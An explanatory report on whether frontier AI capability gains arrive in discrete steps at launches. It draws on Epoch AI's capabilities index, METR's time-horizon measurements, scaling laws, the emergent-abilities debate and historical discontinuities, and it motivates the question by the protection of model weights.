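# Step changes in frontier AI models and whether capability gains cluster at launches

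## What a step change, a checkpoint and a launch are

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them, and new ones appear every few months, sometimes every few weeks. A launch usually comes with a table of test scores, and occasionally the scores are far above those of every earlier model. Forecasters want to know whether capability really advances in jumps, or climbs steadily and looks jumpy because companies release models one at a time. The question also matters to people who work on computer security, because a finished model is a set of files that somebody could steal, and the files would be worth most to a thief if they held a large gain that nobody outside the company had yet.

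### From training run to launch

A model starts as a very large collection of random numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest training run, thousands of chips process text and other general data for weeks or months. At each step, the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Chips fail often in runs of this size, so engineers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one when something breaks. Someone could therefore steal a checkpoint within days of the start of training, though the early ones are of little use to anyone.

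Developers call the last checkpoint of pretraining the base model. It has absorbed a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it tends to continue a text instead of answering a question. Post-training turns it into a product. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Extended reinforcement learning produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Post-training also produces checkpoints, often in several branches, because teams try different recipes on the same base model. A thief who took a late post-training checkpoint would have something close to the finished model, whereas a stolen base model would still need post-training.

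Staff next test what a candidate checkpoint can do and how it misbehaves, while colleagues may already be using it to write code. The weights are now on the servers that run the model as well as in storage, so more copies exist and more people work with them. If the tests go badly, the developer may return to post-training, so the checkpoint that launches may not be the one employees first used.

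A launch can be a restricted release, which gives access only to selected partners, or a general release. In both cases, customers send requests to servers and get answers back, but they don't receive the model's weights. The exception is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, so there is no need to steal them. Even without the weights, rivals with access to a model can train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

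The release lag is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. "Finishing" could mean the end of pretraining, the first internal use or the end of safety testing, so a lag is hard to interpret unless its starting date is specified.

### Three separate claims

People often treat three claims as one: that capability rises in steps, that the public sees it rise in steps, and that the gains are concentrated in a few unreleased checkpoints. Any of these can be true without the others.

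If a developer's best checkpoint improves by the same small amount every week, but the developer launches a model only twice a year, outsiders see two jumps a year even though capability rises steadily. Just before a launch, the newest checkpoint holds about six months of gains that nobody outside has, but the checkpoints from the previous two weeks hold nearly as much. If a developer instead finds a new training method that sharply raises capability within one run, and releases weakened versions before the full model, outsiders see gradual improvement even though capability jumped. In that case, a few checkpoint files also hold nearly all of the gain for a while.

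Charts of public models show the progress the public sees. Inferring what happened inside a company requires further evidence, such as internal measurements or dated training records.

### How to measure a step

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, needed a way to compare jumps in fields as different as ship size and explosives. Its answer, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, is to ask how early a development arrived, given the earlier trend:

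$$\text{size of step} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{previous value}}{\text{earlier rate of progress}} - \text{time since the previous value}$$

A step change is a gain clearly larger than the earlier trend predicts for that date. Suppose the record on an invented index of AI capability has been rising by 1 point a month and stands at 112 in January. In April a new model scores 121. At the old rate, that 9-point gain would have taken nine months, until October, but it took three, so the model is six months early.

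The answer depends heavily on the earlier rate. If an analyst had looked further back and settled on 0.75 points a month, the same model would be nine months early. AI Impacts lets its researchers judge which trend to use, and marks a discontinuity as "robust" only where a researcher sees a clear departure from an established trend. When the earlier points are few or scattered, it is not surprising for a new point to miss the trend line.

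If a metric doesn't improve for years and then makes up all of the expected progress at once, the formula gives zero. So if a developer releases nothing for a year and then launches a model that improves on its last by a year's expected progress, the launch is big but isn't a step change.

AI Impacts listed only jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, and it found them rare. That threshold is too high for current AI, where models a year apart differ greatly, so this report measures steps in months or years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives computer chess in 2007 as an example of a jump worth slightly more than five years.

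A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. If the invented index keeps rising by 1 point a month after the April model, every later model is also six months early but the lead never grows, so the April model was a step. If the index instead rises by 2 points a month, the lead over the old trend grows with every release, and the trend has broken. On launch day nobody can tell which of the two has happened. AI Impacts' rule of thumb is to keep the old trend after one surprising point and start a new one after two in a row.

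*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a statistical version of the same idea. It fits a line with one bend to the scores of frontier models, estimates the date of the bend from the data, and finds that progress was nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The method is designed to detect trend breaks, which are changes in slope, rather than steps. On simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average.

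### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The scores in that analysis come from the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI publishes. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Within a year or two, the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, so its scores no longer distinguish them. The ECI addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, using models tested on more than one benchmark to link them.

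Ho and colleagues assume that the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how fast scores rise as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model two units better scores 88%. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

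The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of unit doesn't affect the measurement of steps, because dividing a gain by the earlier rate cancels the unit.

The shape of the curve affects the relative size of gains. In the example above, going from 50% to 73% and going from 73% to 88% count as equal gains in ability only because the curve is logistic. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes the first gain about one and a half times the second. Both versions fitted the data about equally well, so the data don't determine which spacing is right. On any one benchmark, the choice of curve doesn't change the order of the models, but it does change the distances between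 them, and identifying a step change depends on those distances.

The apparent size of a step also depends on which benchmarks are included, because a single score cannot describe a model fully. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images, so adding new coding benchmarks would tend to raise the scores of such models. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and refitted, the yearly rate of progress moved by about a fifth in either direction, and any calculation of a step divides by that rate. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model and refits everything as results arrive, so the apparent size of a step can change months after the launch.

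### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, built its yardstick in a unit that needs no explanation: human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An easy one asks which of four files is a shell script and takes a person three seconds. A hard one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of each task. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted

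$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where *t* is the human time for the task and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the ECI formula, with measured human time standing in for fitted difficulty. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. That value of *h* is the model's time horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third,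 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for real work, and horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter. But researchers can measure performance at the 50% level. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones.

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height. Horizons run from seconds for the oldest models to many hours for recent ones, so on an ordinary axis everything before the last year or two would lie flat along the bottom. The logarithmic scale also turns steady doubling into a straight line, so a reader can measure a step against it. If horizons double every six months, and a new model has four times the horizon of a record set three months earlier, it has made two doublings,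 or twelve months of progress, in three months and is nine months ahead of the trend.

That calculation treats every doubling as an equal gain, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that they are not. They reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. A model that improved modestly while crossing the 2 to 30 minute range would seem to leap on METR's chart.

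Single measurements are also imprecise, which is a problem for claims of a step change because they are usually about one point on the trend. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even the older, narrower margin of about a factor of two each way equals one doubling each way, or six months in the example above. Errors tend to push all models' figures in the same direction, so the slope of the trend is more certain than any one point on it, and a comparison between two models is somewhat more certain than either figure alone.

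The scale has been weakest at the top. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. METR (2026) later corrected its fitting method, which cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, and by May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

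The ECI draws on many more kinds of test than the time horizon does, but a time horizon can be interpreted on its own. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Both trend lines plot public models by release date, and METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so a checkpoint that existed inside a company for four months before launch appears on these charts four months late.

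### What the answer changes for those guarding weights

A security team has to decide which checkpoints need the strictest protection, and for how long. If capability rises evenly from one checkpoint to the next, a theft on any day puts the thief ahead of public models by roughly the release lag, so the team has to keep the same level of protection all year. If one finished checkpoint contains a large step, theft is most dangerous before that checkpoint launches, and tightly controlling a small number of copies would prevent most of the loss. According to AI Impacts, a discontinuity on the way to human-level AI would make it more likely that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage. A thief with enough computing power to run the model could gain such an advantage without doing any of the research.

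## Why steady progress can still arrive in steps

Outsiders see a jump at each launch even when progress is steady, and the size of that jump is easy to predict. If capability rises at a steady rate *r*, and a record model comes out *d* days after the previous record, its expected gain is

$$\text{gain} = r \times d$$

Epoch AI estimates that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, records set 30 days apart differ by 1.2 points, those 60 days apart by 2.3, and those 350 days apart by 13.4. A 13.4-point gain is two-thirds of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and would attract a lot of attention at launch, but AI Impacts' formula gives a step size of zero for all three gains.

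Epoch AI's data, which run to September 2026, contain thirteen record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. On average, a new record came every 53 days and gained 2.2 points, close to the formula's 2.0. That match is almost automatic because Epoch AI fitted the rate of 14 points a year to the same thirteen models. Individual launches fit much less well. OpenAI's o3 gained 2.4 points only 16 days after the previous record, compared with the formula's 0.6, and o3-pro gained 0.5 points 55 days later, compared with 2.1. But the 90% confidence interval on a typical score extends about 1.5 to 3 points either way, so when records come every month or two, the error is about as large as the gain.

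Long gaps between records have become rare. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4's record by 0.3 points, although at the trend rate of 6 points a year the gain should have been about 6. GPT-4 had come out ahead of the trend, so its rivals spent most of that year catching up. A long gap produces a big gain only if the previous record wasn't already ahead of the trend.

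The number of releases also affects how smooth a chart looks. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* argues that rewarding researchers for setting records adds more points to the curve. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. To guard against this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) drew straight lines between successive records and used the daily values along them, and it still found an acceleration.

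### What scaling laws can forecast

The main theoretical reason to expect steady progress comes from scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to a model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve as

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where *C* is the computing power, *c* is the loss that no amount of computing power removes, and *b* is negative. If *b* were −0.05, to take an invented value, every tenfold increase in computing power would cut the removable part of the loss by 11%, and no particular size of model would bring a sudden drop.

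OpenAI fitted the curve to small models that it had trained the same way as GPT-4, but with about 10,000 times less computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, OpenAI very accurately forecast the model's final loss on a collection of its own code.

Few people care about a model's loss itself, so OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. This time it used models trained with about 1,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and extended a similar curve for each group. Most of the forecasts were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

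OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method works only if the small models solve a problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI also reported that larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect until GPT-4 reversed the pattern, so anyone extending the earlier results would have forecast a decline. OpenAI could forecast improvement in abilities that small models already had to some degree, but it had no comparable method for abilities they lacked.

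A scaling law also relates loss to computing power, not to the date. If a developer trains a model with far more computing power than before, capability can jump from one month to the next even though the loss still follows the scaling law.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). In Google's LaMDA family, the same jump came only at 68 billion.

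Results on a test called Word in Context show how hard such jumps are to foresee. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and none of the design changes they had proposed, later did better than guessing.

The main reply came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), who argue that researchers create most of these jumps by the way they score the answers. Suppose a task needs *L* correct steps in a row, such as the digits of a long sum, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*. If errors are independent, then

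$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^{L}, \qquad \text{average number of wrong steps} = L(1-p)$$

The table applies this to a 20-step task and a hypothetical series of models, each making half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Error rate per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 20% | 4 | 1% |
| 10% | 2 | 12% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% |
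| 2.5% | 0.5 | 60% |

The error rate halves with each model, but on a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer, the first two models score close to zero and then scores climb steeply. A small test makes the start of the climb look even more abrupt. With 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero, and the second might too.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the pattern held when they tested it. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The models seemed to acquire these skills suddenly when only perfect answers counted, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many characters were wrong. Testing with many more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance.

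"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that was the source of many claimed emergent abilities. Two all-or-nothing scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there. Both methods are common, so that share alone doesn't show that the scoring caused the jumps. Better evidence is that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when the researchers rescored them with the Brier score, which takes account of how much probability the model gives to each answer.

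Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their examples, they found that loss was already improving among models whose scores were still near chance. But they doubted that harsh scoring was the full explanation, since it doesn't account for the sudden improvement in intermediate steps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports that doubt. It tracked performance on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and on a second multiple-choice test as models were trained. Performance began to improve only when loss fell below a certain level, even under the Brier score.

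Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile the two sides in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Researchers usually train one model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models. Those of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups: some mostly succeeded and others mostly failed. Below a minimum size none succeeded, and above it the proportion of successes rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model per size would see a sudden jump at the first size where that model happened to succeed.

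The results still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They made 80 copies of its smallest version, randomised part of each, and retrained them on data that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies relearned how to answer in the required format, while others scored near zero. A version three times larger relearned the format every time.

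Jumps also happen within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied saved checkpoints from 50 small models, ten at each of five sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence it had seen once before. Its probability of giving the right answer stayed near zero for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied with the random seed, though larger models tended to learn the task earlier. The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the ability.

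This is direct evidence that neighbouring checkpoints can differ sharply, but only in one narrow skill and in models far smaller than any frontier model. General capability depends on many skills. If a model learns 1,000 separate skills at random moments during training, it will pick up about 10 in each hundredth of the run, give or take 3, so its overall score will rise fairly steadily even though it learns each skill suddenly. General capability can jump only if the model learns many skills at around the same time, which requires a common cause.

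Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers call an ability emergent merely because nobody trained the model for it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether the term should cover an ability that jumps under pass-or-fail scoring but improves smoothly under a finer measure. The answer depends on what the measurement is for. Someone who needs a 20-step job finished cares about the last column of the table, where the jump is real. The first column is more useful to a developer forecasting the next model, because it gives several generations of warning.

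*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears when answers are scored on a continuous scale, when easy and hard questions are analyzed separately, and when the prompt is reworded. Few claimed jumps have passed all of these tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes researchers as divided over how unpredictable new abilities are.

### Larger models and new methods

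An unusually large training run could improve many skills at once. Developers sometimes train a new, larger size of model in a single run instead of working up to it. Suppose the computing power used to train record models normally grows fourfold a year, and a developer uses ten times as much as the record model of six months ago. Tenfold growth would normally take about 20 months, so the run is about 14 months ahead of the trend. If capability follows computing power, the model's capabilities are also about 14 months ahead.

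Such a lead should shrink, because the developer has spent early what the industry was going to spend anyway, and its next model is unlikely to be ten times larger again. Over the following 14 months, rivals reach the same size on the ordinary schedule, and the record returns to the old trend. The trend would change only if spending kept growing faster than before.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes an extreme case from shipbuilding, the SS Great Eastern. Launched in 1858, it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

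A new training method has a different effect, because every later model can use it. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from Epoch AI, gives two examples, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the arrival of reasoning models. If a method brings a fixed improvement, later models should stay above the old trend by a constant amount. If developers can keep getting more out of it, for instance by using more reinforcement learning in each new model, the trend's slope should change as well.

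Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the change may be smaller elsewhere. The data are also thin. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr counts only about 20 effective data points in METR's series, too few to reliably distinguish a change of slope from luck.

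The effect of a new method can also depend on model size. Wei and colleagues report that asking models to reason step by step helped only once they reached roughly 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but improved it at around 100 billion. Developers would have dropped either technique if they had tried it on small models, but would have seen a sudden gain if they had first tried it on a large one.

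The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a jump of this kind. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to compete with ships. The first that could crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace observes that several years of gradual improvement in speed appeared in the record all at once, when range passed a threshold. Aircraft were also improving faster than ships, so the trend after such a jump should be steeper than the one before it.

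### How often other technologies have jumped

All these mechanisms are plausible, so it helps to know how often technologies have jumped in practice. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and superconductors. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. Ten events, including the Great Eastern, produced a jump equal to more than a century of earlier progress that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. On average, these larger jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend.

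AI Impacts looked for technologies in which progress seemed likely to have jumped, and offered a bounty for suggestions, so its researchers treat their figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. The two trends related to AI, in computer chess and image recognition, contained no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. This is little reassurance about current AI, because the threshold is so high.

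In the same data, jumps often seem to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a surprising launch is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and forecasters should be slower to assume a return to trend.

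AI Impacts has answered several arguments for expecting AI to jump more than other technologies. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple insight. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things and large jumps are still rare. Another is that a developer can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it is trained. But those copies usually replace thousands of copies of a slightly worse program, so copying can amplify a jump without causing one.

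A third argument is that more hardware might bring disproportionate gains. AI Impacts replies that developers would then already be using as much hardware as they could, unless the opportunity to use more arrived suddenly. A large new data centre can provide such an opportunity, so this exception could matter for frontier models. AI Impacts also accepts that it should change its view if recent AI progress turns out to include a substantial jump on a measure that people had been trying to improve.

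A more basic objection is that almost any invention will show a jump if someone picks the measure afterwards. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but not clearly an advance in energy per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge jump for a message of 140 characters, but one longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The choice of trend curve also matters. The Great Eastern was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if their growth was already accelerating towards a limit.

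Grace's figures suggest this is a general problem. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The choice of measure can also hide a jump, because with enough hindsight people can often find a quantity that rose smoothly throughout, even if nobody affected by the invention was tracking it.

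The best protection is to choose a broad measure before a launch. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon are both fairly broad, but researchers devised them after GPT-4 and the first reasoning models came out, so they offer that protection only for later launches.

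## What public capability trends show at each launch

The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon now cover enough launches for researchers to test directly whether progress among public models has changed speed and whether any single launch falls far from the trend formed by the others. Progress sped up in 2024, though the size and cause of the change are less certain than the usual figures suggest. Since then, no model that set a record on the Epoch index has come out more than about six weeks ahead of the trend. But the measurements are too coarse to reveal a small step, and they can leave out models that never had a general release.

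### Did progress speed up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration. The first two were its own index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. For the third, it combined mathematics tests ranging from competition problems to FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions. The fourth came from WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools.

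For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves. The simplest was a straight line. Another was a line that could bend once, and a third was two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, even if it is useless for forecasting, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data not used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the first few models, predicted later ones, and recorded the errors. Then it added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. The main measure was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also dropped individual data points to check whether a different curve would then predict best.

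The two unconnected lines predicted best on every measure except WeirdML, which is the basis for the finding that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. But several of the upward curves also predicted well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The jump itself is also in some doubt, because a smooth upward curve has no step and the data don't clearly favour the two lines over it.

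On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at problems like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The rates of 14 and 6 points a year come from Epoch AI's September 2026 update of this work's index analysis. The slower rate depends heavily on GPT-4. Epoch AI starts the non-reasoning trend line at GPT-4 because it considers it the first true frontier model in its data, and GPT-4's year in the lead flattens the line.

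Without GPT-4, a line through the other nine non-reasoning records, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, rises by about 11 points a year (calculated from Epoch AI's published scores). Reasoning models' scores would then be rising only about 30% faster. Leaving GPT-4 out biases the comparison in the other direction, because the line then omits the quiet year after GPT-4 and looks steeper. Still, the record was already rising quickly in the first half of 2024, before any reasoning model was public.

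An earlier Epoch AI study, using data up to December 2025, also dates the change to before reasoning models. Like Ho and colleagues, it fitted a line with one bend and placed the bend in April 2024. The slope rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending shortly before OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview in September.

That doesn't rule out a jump in September, because a line with one bend can't represent a jump, and fitting one to data that contains a jump would probably place the bend too early. There is therefore good evidence that public models have improved faster since 2024, but weaker evidence that reasoning models were the whole reason. Epoch AI notes that developers also began using more reinforcement learning, and more computing power to run each model, around the same time.

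### Thirteen record models against the trend

The table below compares each launch with the trend, using the September data. The scores and trend values come from Epoch AI, and the last two columns are calculated from the unrounded values.

| Record model | Release date | Score | Trend on that day | Difference from trend | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.7 | – |
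| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 145.1 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.4 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 147.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 | 2.0 |
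| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 157.1 | −0.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | +0.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 | 0.8 |

o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro are furthest above the line, each by about 1.6 points, or six weeks of progress. GPT-5 Pro is furthest below, about eight weeks behind. On average, records were a little under 1 point from the line, or about three weeks of progress.

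AI Impacts' formula compares a model with the previous record instead of the trend line, and it gives somewhat larger steps. By this formula, o1 came two months early and o3 nearly seven weeks early. But o1's figure is its gain over o1-mini, which was a small, cheap model.

All thirteen records fall inside Epoch AI's 90% band, the range in which it would expect the next record to land. The band is wide because it allows for uncertainty in the trend line and the usual scatter around it. Its upper edge was about 3 points above the line in late 2024 and nearly 5 points above by April 2026. To leave the band, a model would have had to be almost three months ahead of the trend in 2024 and four months ahead in 2026. The result rules out large steps, but a step equal to two months of progress could easily go unnoticed.

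Some launches raised the record much more than others, but this is not much evidence of uneven progress, because the time between launches also varied. The record rose by 25.8 points over twelve launches, and the three largest gains, by o1, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, account for 46% of that rise. If every gain had been equal, any three launches would account for 25%. But some records came 16 days after the last one and others more than 100, so even if capability had risen at a constant rate, the three launches with the longest waits would have accounted for 41%.

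Comparing models with a line fitted to those same models is partly circular, because an unusually good model pulls the line towards itself. As a partial check, we can fit a line to only the first six records, ending with GPT-5 in August 2025. That line also rises by 14 points a year. It gives 162.1 for Claude Fable 5, ten months later, and Epoch AI scored it at 162.5. The seven later records miss the line by 1 point on average. Epoch AI recalculates all its scores as results arrive, so the later results have influenced the earlier scores and this is not a true forecast. Still, the rate seems to have been steady over the whole period.

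Including only record-setting models could also bias the results, since a model is more likely to set a record if its score happens to be too high. Epoch AI checked for this in its April study by repeating the analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its broad conclusions stayed the same.

### Steps within one company

A trend line through the industry's records can hide a step at a single developer. When Claude Fable 5 came out, the record rose by only 0.8 points, because GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached nearly the same level. But Anthropic's best public score on the index rose by almost 4.8 points, from the 157.7 that Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out only twelve days earlier. At the trend rate, the industry takes about four months to gain that much.

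The two models' 90% intervals barely overlap, so the gain is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain. Opus 4.8 was about fourteen weeks behind the industry trend, and Fable 5 was two weeks ahead of it. The step was large relative to Anthropic's own record, and it returned the company to roughly the industry trend.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.2 points higher than the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a bigger gain than Anthropic's. But the two Google releases were more than five months apart, and most of that gain was expected at the trend rate. By AI Impacts' formula, Gemini 3 Pro was about three weeks ahead of schedule for Google, while Fable 5 was more than three months ahead for Anthropic.

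Whether a model looks early or late also depends on which rival it is compared with. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that Fable 5 launched nearly 5 points ahead of any other developer's best model on the company's own index. The closest competitor it named was GPT-5.5. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day as GPT-5.5, scores 3 points higher than the standard version. Fable 5 was seven weeks early measured against GPT-5.5 but four weeks late measured against GPT-5.5 Pro.

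### The autumn 2026 models

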